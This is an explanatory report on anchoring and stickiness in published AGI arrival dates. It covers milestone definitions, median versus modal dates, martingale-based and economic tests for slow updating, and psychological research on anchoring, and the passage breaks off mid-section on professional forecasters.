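# Anchoring and stickiness in stated AGI arrival dates

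## What a stated AGI date is and what it means for it to stick

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Nobody knows when such a system will arrive, and people disagree about what would count as one, but researchers, company heads and forecasting groups still publish dates and often change them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term. A shift in the right direction can still be smaller than the forecasters' own evidence warrants, and this is a separate question from whether their dates are accurate.

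### What the date refers to

A forecaster dates a particular event, called the milestone. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives dates for three milestones, the most advanced of which is artificial superintelligence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put AC in early 2032 and TED-AI in January 2035, so the choice of milestone changed his date by about three years.

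The definition of AGI can change a stated date by decades. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines can fully take over every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly alike, but the median answers in the 2023 survey, as reported by Sarma and colleagues, were 69 years apart, at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Framing the question differently can also shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

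### One point on a curve

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and the published date is one point from that spread. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) illustrates this in *Broad Timelines* with the early-2026 forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague at the AI Futures Project. All the years below describe that forecast.

| Point on the curve | Year |
| --- | --- |
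| 10% chance of arrival by | 2027 |
| Most likely single year (modal date) | 2028 |
| 50% chance of arrival by (median date) | 2030 |
| 90% chance of arrival by | some time after 2050 |

The modal date comes before the median date because the distribution is skewed to the right. TED-AI cannot arrive in a year that has already passed, but it could arrive decades from now, so the probability climbs quickly to a peak and then declines slowly. Only 27% of the probability has accumulated by the peak, and the total does not reach 50% until 2030. Ord also divides the same distribution by American presidential terms: 28% falls in the term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

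Confusion between the mode and the median has already produced spurious revisions. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs away that year. One co-author explained in the comments under Ord's essay that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that he then moved to 2028, and rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. The year in the title therefore ended up as something close to a modal date. (On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wrote down what it thought most likely, and grants that one could argue over whether that means the median or the mode.) When the group published a new forecasting model some months later, four newspapers compared the old modal date with the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. One of them, the Washington Post, also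 compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about a year less than the distance from the 2027 of the title to his new median.

Ord would rather people gave ranges, since most listeners treat a named year as a deadline and may complain if it passes and nothing has happened. His own range for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. But forecasters have mostly recorded medians. The AI Futures Project chose the median for its own history because it has the longest record, as it does in surveys and on forecasting platforms. From here on, "date" means a median date unless otherwise stated.

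### Individuals, surveys and platforms

Dates come from three kinds of source, and a revision means something different in each.

Individuals are the easiest to follow because the same person made every forecast. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. But people speaking in public may have purposes besides accuracy. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously. A commenter under Ord's essay states probabilities close to a personal view to avoid "deference cascades", in which people copy one another's numbers, but withholds a fuller view that gives weight to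 other experts and has a somewhat later median. Stated dates can therefore be more or less sticky than the beliefs behind them.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts draws a fresh sample each time, a design called a repeated cross-section, so these shifts don't show how much any particular researcher changed their mind. A panel can show that because it puts the same questions to the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one on AI since 2025.

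Forecasting platforms are websites where volunteers enter a probability curve for a question and the site pools the entries. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the pooled median was July 2032 after 1,741 people had forecast. The middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041, about four and a half years before the median and nine and a half after it, the same lopsided shape as Kokotajlo's curve. If someone enters a curve and never returns, it may still count towards the total, and such stale forecasts can keep the group's date in place even after all the active forecasters have changed theirs.

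### When a date is sticky

An anchor is a number already in mind that pulls a later estimate towards itself. For an AGI date, the anchor might be the forecaster's own last published year, a famous year that someone else named, or a figure in the wording of a question. Anchoring can make a forecast sticky, meaning that it moves less than the forecaster's own evidence warrants, but other causes can too. For example, a company head who privately expects AGI in 2029 but keeps saying 2035 to avoid embarrassment has a sticky public date without anchoring.

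The simplest way to write stickiness down is partial adjustment, in which the forecaster covers only a fraction of the distance from the old number to the new one:

new stated date = old stated date + k × (new estimate − old stated date)

Here k lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the forecaster adjusts fully, and at 0 not at all. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster with a k of 0.4 has been saying 2040, then reconsiders everything afresh and arrives at 2030. The next stated date is 2036. If no further news comes and the forecaster repeats the exercise, the date drops to between 2033 and 2034, and the time after that to about 2032. One piece of news has led to a series of small revisions in the same direction, a pattern that some formal tests for stickiness are designed to detect.

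The "new estimate" has to be the forecaster's complete view, with the old reasons still counted. Somebody who moves only halfway to the year that one new model or benchmark implies may be right to do so, because the old view also contained information. In April 2025, for example, two versions of a model built by Lifland's team gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat stronger than AC. Lifland stated 2030 because he thought the model might be confused or missing something. At the time, an outside observer would have found it hard to tell his caution from stickiness. That summer the team corrected the model, and Lifland moved his AGI median later, from 2031 to 2033. In August 2026, he wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that his 2030 now looked more right than the model's late 2028.

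Redefinition, a change in what counts as the milestone, can move a stated date when nobody's view of progress has changed, or hide a change of view by keeping the date the same. AGI is easy to redefine because its boundaries are unclear. Ord compares the term to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from the valley but has an edge that is hard to find from inside the mist. He also mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is a mild, openly declared example of redefinition. It reports dates that had hardly moved and were slightly earlier, and announces that the forecasts will from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. On its own, the new assumption can only bring a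 date nearer, so a forecaster who had previously allowed for such delays and kept the same date would in effect have lengthened their timeline. The update says that the forecasters had not thought much about this before and that some of them were already assuming full speed, so the effect on their figures was probably small.

### Standing still for good reasons

Leaving a stated AGI date unchanged may be justified. This report calls such a date stable, and a stable date can come about in two ways.

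In the first case, events go as the forecaster expected, so the forecaster has no reason to revise the date. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 in both August 2021 and early 2022, and he later wrote that things had since gone "mostly as I expected". This is his own account, though, and it is slightly at odds with the record, in which his median is 2027 by the end of 2022.

In the second, evidence for earlier and later dates roughly cancels out. A commenter under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described how 2025 had changed their forecast. AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad made some kinds of AGI in 2026 or 2027 more likely. The uneven abilities produced by the latest training methods made other kinds less likely before 2030. Larger expected computing budgets raised the odds for the early 2030s. The commenter's median "remains around 2032-2033",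 perhaps a year earlier than before. Someone who looked only at the median would have missed how much the probabilities had shifted.

A forecaster can learn something without changing their median. Kokotajlo estimated AC in August 2026 by three separate methods and got nearly the same answer from each. His median barely changed, but he became somewhat more confident in it, which narrowed his distribution.

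A forecast can also stand still in two ways, because a forecaster can repeat either the same year (a fixed date) or the same distance from the present (a fixed interval). The famous fixed date is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2029. Kokotajlo also kept to a fixed date, a median of 2027, from December 2022 until January 2025. He then switched to 2028, so in February 2025 his median was about three years away, as it had been in February 2024. Two readings a year apart are too few to establish a habit of repeating the same interval. Platt's law, a standing joke about the whole field, describes such a habit, with human-level AI always thirty years away.

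Repeating the same date and repeating the same number of years away both imply something about progress. While Kokotajlo repeated 2027, the distance to it shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half, which committed him to the view that two years' worth of progress had taken place. Repeating the same interval can be correct, though it looks lazier. Suppose January 2029 comes with no TED-AI and no other news. The 28% that his early-2026 curve put before that date is gone. Half of the remaining 72% is 36%, and 35% falls in the presidential term that starts then, so the new median is just after January 2033. That is four years away, as the median was in early 2026. Anyone still saying 2030 would need positive evidence of fast progress to justify it.

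A forecaster's successive dates rarely settle whether they are sticky, because that also depends on what the forecaster learned in between, and in late 2026 people disagree about that. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote of a wave of shortened dates that many "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were the furthest behind. This is stronger evidence of error than of stickiness, since a person can start out too slow and still respond well to each surprise. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,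 argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real work lags far behind the benchmarks that influential forecasts extrapolate from. If he is right, some of those who declined to follow the benchmarks judged well, and the danger is that dates have moved too much.

Stated AGI dates may move less than they should. If they do, the remedy depends on whether forecasters are anchored to their old numbers or afraid of ridicule, or whether platforms are full of stale entries. An outsider who has only the published dates and a rough idea of the news needs some way to tell these causes apart.

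## How to tell a sticky date from a stable one

Judging whether a forecaster moved too little requires knowing how far a good forecaster would have moved. Probability theory gives only part of the answer, because it constrains the probability that AGI arrives by a particular year. Forecasters mostly publish median dates, which are not constrained in the same way.

### Why a median moves later when nothing happens

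A rational forecaster cannot expect a probability to move in a known direction. If someone puts AGI by 2040 at 50% but expects, on average, to be saying 60% next month, the grounds for the extra ten points are already in hand and the right answer today is 60%. This is the martingale property. With p as the probability that AGI arrives by 2040:

expected value of the next p, given everything known now = p now

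The rule applies only to averages. A forecaster can be nearly sure that p will fall a little, as long as a small chance of a large rise offsets the likely fall.

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, so the median date is 2040. The forecaster also thinks the hazard rate is constant, meaning that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, is always the same. That rate is ln 2 ÷ 20, or about 3.5% a year. Six years pass without AGI or any other relevant news. The forecaster's hazard rate has not changed, so AGI still has a 50% chance of arriving within the next 20 years, and the median is now 2046.

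Meanwhile the probability of AGI by 2040 has dropped to 38%, because only 14 of the 20 years are left. This is consistent with the martingale rule. In 2020 the forecaster gave a 19% chance that AGI would arrive before 2026, which would raise the probability to 100%, and 19% of 100% plus 81% of 38% is 50%. The median, however, doesn't average out to its original value. It becomes 2046 in the 81% of cases where AGI hasn't arrived, and the date of arrival, about 2023 on average, in the other 19%. The average across all cases is late 2041, more than a year and a half after the original median of 2040.

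Anyone who publishes an AGI date does so before AGI has arrived. As time passes without AGI or other news, the probability of AGI by a fixed year falls and the median arrival date moves later.

Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. If they say the same in 2026, the 50% has to fit into 14 years instead of 20, which raises the hazard rate from about 3.5% to 5.0% a year, an increase of more than 40%. A forecaster who repeats 2040 without evidence of faster progress has not redone the calculation. One who moves the date to 2043 will probably be described as having lengthened their timeline, although their hazard rate has risen to about 4.1%.

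Few people believe in a constant hazard rate. For any other curve, the forecaster finds the no-news median as with Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, by discarding the years that have passed and finding the year that splits the remaining probability in half. Someone who in 2020 put nearly all their probability between 2035 and 2045 would have lost almost none of it by 2026, and could repeat 2040 without any news. An outsider therefore needs the whole curve to know how the date should move without news, and people who name a date in an interview rarely give one.

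Another way around the problem is to ask for the probability that AGI arrives in a later window, given that it hasn't arrived before the window opens. For the constant-hazard forecaster, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2030, given none before, was 29% in 2020 and is the same in 2026. For the forecaster who kept the date at 2040 by raising the hazard rate, it has risen from 29% to 39%, a change that can't be seen from the date alone.

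### The trail that partial adjustment leaves

The partial-adjustment formula is easier to test when it shows the weight on the old number, λ, in place of the share of the distance covered, k (so λ = 1 − k):

stated date = λ × previous stated date + (1 − λ) × new estimate

Suppose a forecaster has always said 2045. After some news, a fresh estimate would be 2033, and for simplicity it stays there. With a λ of 0.5, the forecaster's stated dates are as follows.

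| Statement | Stated date | Revision (years) | Distance left to 2033 (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the news | 2045 | | |
| 1 | 2039 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | 2036 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2034.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2033.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Each revision is λ times the one before, and this run of shrinking revisions in one direction is the signature of a sticky date.

A forecaster who is learning rationally can produce the same pattern. Such a forecaster might be unsure whether fast AI progress is a lasting trend or a burst with a 30% chance of ending in any given year, and start at 50% on each. If progress continues, the probability of a lasting trend should rise to 59% after one year, then 67%, 74% and 81%. Every change is upward, and the changes shrink from nearly 9 points to about 6. The martingale property still holds, because each year progress could have stopped, which would have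 cut the probability of a lasting trend to zero.

Unlike a forecaster with a sticky date, a rational learner could have written down the whole sequence of dates in advance. Forecasters could let others check their later revisions by saying today what date they will give if some benchmark is beaten by next summer and what date they will give if it isn't, but hardly any do this for AGI.

### Three tests from economics

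For decades, economists have tested whether forecasters are slow to adjust their predictions, mostly for quantities such as inflation and company earnings, whose true values are soon known.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test in 1987 that compares each revision with the one before it. If a forecaster has used all the available information, an earlier revision should be no help in predicting the next. Under partial adjustment it does help, since the formula above implies that

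revision now = λ × previous revision + (1 − λ) × change in the new estimate

If changes in the new estimate are unpredictable, regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope of λ. In the table, that slope is 0.5.

This test can be run on AGI dates today because it doesn't require knowing when AGI arrives. But a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arrival each year given that AGI hasn't arrived yet, moves the median one year later every year and would fail the test without having made any mistake. The analyst has to subtract this drift first, which again requires the forecaster's whole probability curve. By chance alone, four independent revisions that are each equally likely to go either way will all go the same way one time in eight.

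The test also misses forecasters who give each piece of evidence too little weight and never make up for it, because only those who catch up late produce runs. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, modelled this permanent underreaction and found that it leaves almost no correlation between one revision and the next.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with the errors that remained after them. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, write the regression in a form that amounts to this:

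outcome − forecast = α + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If β is zero, the revision does not help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the revision was too small. A negative β means it was too large. If AGI arrives in 2033 in the hypothetical example, the remaining error equals the revision in every row of the table, so β is 1. In general, partial adjustment gives β = λ ÷ (1 − λ).

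In surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and other countries, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs that forecasts adjust slowly to news. Their earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), tracked average forecasts after economic shocks and estimated that the forecast errors had a half-life of roughly six months to a year. A group with that half-life that restated its forecast once a year would have a λ between 0.25 and 0.5.

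Nobody can run this test on AGI dates, because the left-hand side of the equation needs an outcome. Replacing the missing outcome with the forecaster's next forecast only turns the test back into Nordhaus's. The test can be run on shorter-range AI forecasts that have already come due, but someone can be slow to update forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and sensible about AGI, or the reverse.

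A positive β in an average also doesn't show that any individual is sticky. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to forecasts of macroeconomic and financial variables and found that individual forecasters typically overreact to information while the consensus underreacts. For example, suppose ten people all say 2045 when news arrives that warrants 2033. Five notice it this year and five next year. The average moves to 2039 and then to 2033, just as one forecaster's date would if they adjusted only halfway at first, even though each person moved the full distance as soon as they heard. If the first five had overshot to 2031, the average would still have reached only 2038 in the first year. A slow-moving survey average or platform median is therefore poor evidence that the people behind it are slow to change their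 own dates.

### Movement against uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

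In their coin example, the probability of two heads in two fair tosses starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty removed. This equality follows from the martingale property and holds whatever the source of the news. Forecasters who overreact show more movement than their loss of uncertainty justifies, and those who underreact show less.

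On this test, the forecasts that more than three thousand people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 moved about 20% too much. This is some of the best evidence against assuming that forecasters in general are sticky, because the questions were similar in kind to AGI questions (will some event happen by some date?), although their horizons were far shorter.

The movement test can be used before the event happens, because the equality holds over any stretch of time. But it needs probabilities, so it can't be applied to a list of published AGI years. Augenblick and Rabin show that when someone reports only an expected value, any sequence of reports could be rational. Going back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 is very odd for the probability of a yes-or-no event, but ordinary for a quantity that could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. A median AGI date has the same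 problem, because there is no fixed scale for judging whether a five-year revision is large or small.

The absence of AGI still distorts the result when forecasts are probabilities for a fixed year. Suppose the constant-hazard forecaster, who is rational by construction, restates the probability of AGI by 2040 every year. It falls from 50% in 2020 to 38% in 2026, in steps of about two points. Total movement is 0.0022, while uncertainty has fallen by 0.0134, six times as much, so the test would indicate severe underreaction. The missing movement is in the 19% of cases where AGI arrived by 2026 and the probability jumped to 100%, and nobody still forecasting AGI's arrival in 2026 can sample those cases.

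A single series of forecasts proves very little, and it can never show underreaction as confidently as it can show overreaction. Someone who starts at 50% and swings between 25% and 75% nine times is almost certainly overreacting, because a rational forecaster would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of moving that much. For underreaction, Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win the election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a tiny chance of making one each day. An observer who starts at 50% raises the probability slightly after each day without a gaffe and, if none comes, reaches 100% with almost no measured movement. A rational forecaster should make similarly small downward revisions if AGI keeps not arriving.

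Pooling forecasters would help if there were enough of them and their answers were roughly independent. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. A forecaster who went from 20% to 60% in one jump would contribute 0.16, so reaching 3 would take nineteen such forecasters. Their independence is also doubtful, because AGI forecasters all watch the same model releases.

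### Predictable updating

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the martingale property to criticise a habit he found in himself. People who gave a low probability to catastrophe from AI became more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected the better model. Carlsmith argued that if the improvement was predictable, they should have worried earlier. His argument was about the probability of catastrophe, but it also applies to the probability of AGI by a given year.

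Carlsmith gives the example of someone who thinks it 80% likely that a future model will be alarmingly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it was, and at 10% if it was less impressive. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, and it should rise only to 50% when the capable model appears. Someone who says 18% today and then jumps to 50% was not averaging over the futures they themselves thought likely. Carlsmith's explanation is that seeing something up close makes it feel real in a way that believing in it from afar does not. In a report two years earlier, he had put catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the arrival of the relevant AI systems at 65%, which implied only about an 8% risk if the systems did arrive. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that when he saw one, and more than doubled his estimate.

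He also says that forecasters should put the chance of a probability ever growing by a factor of x at no more than 1 in x. For example, someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance in 2020 should have thought it at most 20% likely that they would ever raise it to 50%.

An outsider can look for stickiness by checking whether a forecaster expected the result that changed their date. If they had publicly called the result likely but still moved their date five years earlier when it happened, the old date was probably too late given their own expectations. A five-year change may be reasonable if the result astonished them.

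The argument has limits, and Carlsmith names most of them. Only the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities has to match today's, so the forecaster can reasonably expect the next change to go in a particular direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat's crew think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. They also know that a sign a mile downstream will settle whether the waterfall exists, so they expect that their estimate will probably rise to 10%. That rise would be consistent with their earlier estimates, but a jump to 50% on passing the sign would not.

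Breaking the 1-in-x rule once doesn't show that a forecaster did anything wrong, since things with a 20% chance happen often. A hundred forecasters breaking it in the same year is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all have reacted to the same surprise. When a forecaster finds that an old estimate was badly wrong, Carlsmith advises going straight to the new one and saying "oops". He worries that people will hold a new estimate down to look consistent with their past selves, in which case respect for the martingale property would itself produce partial adjustment.

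### The evidence that people overreact

Textbook experiments on belief change mostly find that people update their beliefs too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that almost all of these experiments used strong evidence. In a survey of 21 papers and over 500 experimental conditions, none tested evidence that pointed the right way less than 60% of the time.

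So the researchers tested weaker evidence. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability, and 500 participants saw one card from it and estimated the chance that the deck was green. If the green deck is 55% diamonds and the purple deck 45%, a diamond should move them from 50% to 55%. The researchers varied the mix of cards to produce sixteen strengths of evidence. Participants moved too far when the right answer was below about 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%, with the crossover at about 64%. With the weakest cards, they behaved as though the evidence were twice as strong as it was.

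The researchers fitted a curve in which people perceive evidence of strength S, measured as the logarithm of the odds, as having strength 0.88 × S^0.76. On that curve, evidence that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves them to about 56.5%, and evidence that should move them from 50% to 90% moves them to only 83%. The researchers' explanation is that people aren't sure how strong a piece of evidence is, so they shift their estimate of it towards a middling strength.

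The pattern also held where people had money at stake. In over 5 million bets on sports events and in options on the S&P 500 share index between 1996 and 2018, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified when the deadline was far off, and too little when it was close. For the options, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry. Far from the deadline, a day's news is weak evidence about the final result, and traders treated it as stronger than it was.

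This evidence suggests that AGI dates will move more from month to month than the news justifies. The deadline is years or decades away, and a single benchmark score or product launch is usually weak evidence of when machines will match people at nearly everything. The 20% excess movement among the geopolitical forecasters is consistent with this. A sceptic such as Ramez Naam could add that the benchmarks behind these changes are themselves misleading.

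But several years of AI news may amount to strong evidence. Under the fitted curve, people's response to the same news depends on whether they take it in piece by piece or all at once. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each worth a move from 50% to 55%, should together take someone from 50% to 88%. A person who overreacts to each piece as it arrives would end up at 93%, while someone who ignores the news for years and then takes in all ten pieces at once, as a single strong signal, would reach only 82%. The card experiment suggests that the second person would fall even further short, because participants gave several cards shown together less weight than a single card carrying the same total information. If the same holds for AGI, people who follow the field daily will tend to move too much, and occasional forecasters, such as researchers who answer a single survey, too little. This extrapolates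 from card decks, and nobody has tested it on AGI forecasts.

How dramatic a piece of news looks is a poor guide to its strength as evidence. In 63,601 analysts' forecasts of company revenue, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues found underreaction to ordinary news and overreaction to extreme news. They explain that extreme sales figures mostly come from one-off shocks, so they predict future sales less well than analysts assume. On that reading, extreme figures are weak evidence, and the finding agrees with the card result even though the pattern looks reversed. The equivalent mistake with AGI would be to bring a date forward by years after a spectacular demonstration while barely reacting to a steady trend.

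The comparison with markets is imperfect because a trader can reverse a decision without explaining why, whereas a person who publishes an AGI date has put their name to it. Over- and underreaction to evidence may therefore not fully explain how stated dates move.

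## Adjusting too little from a number already in mind

Someone revising an AGI date already has a number in mind, the date they gave last time. Psychologists have studied this situation for fifty years, and most agree that the earlier number pulls the next estimate towards it. They disagree about why, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

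Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a measure of the effect's size, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

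If both groups would have given the same answer without the wheel, this index equals λ, the weight on the old number in the partial-adjustment formula, and that answer would have been about 34%. Jacowitz and Kahneman measured such a baseline directly by asking a separate calibration group that saw no anchor. They then set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers.

The figure of 0.36 can't be applied directly to AGI dates. The right weight on the wheel of fortune's number is zero because the wheel carries no information about the United Nations, whereas an old AGI date does contain information. A forecaster who has been saying 2045, calculates 2033 and publishes 2037 puts a weight of about 0.33 on the old date, but this is a mistake only if 2033 already reflected everything the forecaster believed.

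People also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order, starting with 8 × 7. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates to students doing the first few multiplications and then adjusting upwards by too little. An AGI forecaster might make the same mistake by extrapolating one benchmark trend and then adding a year or two for everything the trend leaves out.

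### Why people stop short

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. According to Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, people whose starting value doesn't seem plausible adjust in steps until they reach one that does. Since a range of values around the truth usually seems plausible, they stop at the edge of that range nearest the anchor.

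For example, most people asked when George Washington was elected president start from 1776, the year of American independence, and work forwards. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, they don't go far enough. (Washington took office in 1789.) They think of 1776 themselves and know that it is wrong but close. In *Are Adjustments Insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich found that people adjust from anchors of this kind, but not from uncertain numbers supplied by someone else.

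A forecaster's last AGI date is also self-generated, and after enough news the forecaster knows it is wrong. Suppose that any median between 2030 and 2036 then seems plausible. A forecaster who had been saying 2045 would move earlier and stop at 2036, while one who had been saying 2027 would move later and stop at 2030. Their dates would be six years apart even though they have the same evidence and agree on what is plausible.

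On this account, a date should also stay exactly where it is for as long as it remains plausible, which could be a long time for AGI because the plausible range is so wide. Someone with a curve as broad as Kokotajlo's for TED-AI could still find 2040 reasonable after a great deal of news. Once the news ruled out 2040, the date would jump to the near edge of the range. A search for the run of shrinking revisions that a constant λ produces would miss this pattern.

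Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed another explanation, selective accessibility. People test an anchor by looking for reasons it might be right, and those reasons then come to mind more easily when they make their estimate. A forecaster who asks whether 2045 still looks right might think of unreliable robots and earlier waves of hype, and then estimate a date with mostly reasons for delay in mind. Extra time would help someone who stops adjusting too soon, but it might not help this forecaster, who would do better to list reasons for an early date as well.

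Psychologists have not settled how anchoring works. Simmons and colleagues (2010) concluded that the two theories are complementary. They found that people do adjust from numbers supplied by others, but that this is hard to detect when people don't know whether to adjust up or down. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider selective accessibility refuted by more recent experiments. They also tested the adjustment theory and could not confirm it.

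They tested the prediction that, if anchoring comes from stopping too early, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. In the first of four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number. High hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than low ones. Half of the participants had a time limit and answered in about half the time, but the anchors did not affect them significantly more than they affected the other half. None of the four studies, with 898 participants in total, showed an effect of time. In the first, however, people with the limit reported feeling no more hurried than people without it. The researchers also supplied every anchor, so the studies are weak evidence about how forecasters adjust from their own earlier dates.

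Falk Lieder and co-authors argued in 2018 that stopping early can be rational, because each further step away from the anchor takes about as much thought as the one before but removes less error. In the example of a forecaster who moves halfway each time from 2045 towards 2033, the first step removes six years of error and the fourth less than one. Somebody who only needs a rough answer for a podcast might sensibly stop after the second. On this view, stickiness should be worst among people for whom little depends on the date, such as researchers filling in a survey, and mildest among those who plan their careers or investments around it. Röseler and colleagues report that Lieder's team did find people relying more on anchors when time was costly, but they doubt that the task was similar enough to the usual experiments to count as anchoring.

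People may also dislike large adjustments as such. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) used the last digit of each participant's mobile phone number to vary how extreme an adjustment would look. Participants could see that the cue was random, but it still affected how far they adjusted. A ten-year revision to an AGI date may look extreme simply because other forecasters are revising theirs by one or two years.

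### How large the effect is

The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements and puts the average difference between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at 0.825 standard deviations, so a typical answer from the high-anchor group is higher than about 80% of answers from the low-anchor group. The effect remains large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

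Results vary widely around the average, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect is smaller, and sometimes absent, when the anchor is a random number, when people have an incentive to be accurate, or when the experimenters try to counteract the bias. The most famous anchor, the wheel of fortune, gives a random number, so it is one of the weaker kinds. Anchors that look informative have more influence, and part of that influence may be reasonable, because people are treating the anchor as evidence. A forecaster's own old date is about as informative as an anchor can be, so it should influence the new date strongly, but for the same reason that influence is the hardest to call a bias.

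Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, that tests of how prone a person is to anchoring don't measure the trait reliably. Such tests are therefore a poor basis for deciding which forecasters' AGI dates to discount, since someone who anchors when estimating river lengths may not do so when forecasting AGI.

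### People who forecast for a living

Professional economic forecasters have every reason to be accurate, and they soon find out whether they were. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, asked whether their average forecasts of monthly figures such as retail sales were still too close to the previous month's figure. They regressed the forecast error on the distance between the forecast and the anchor:

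actual figure − forecast = γ × (forecast − last month's figure) + noise

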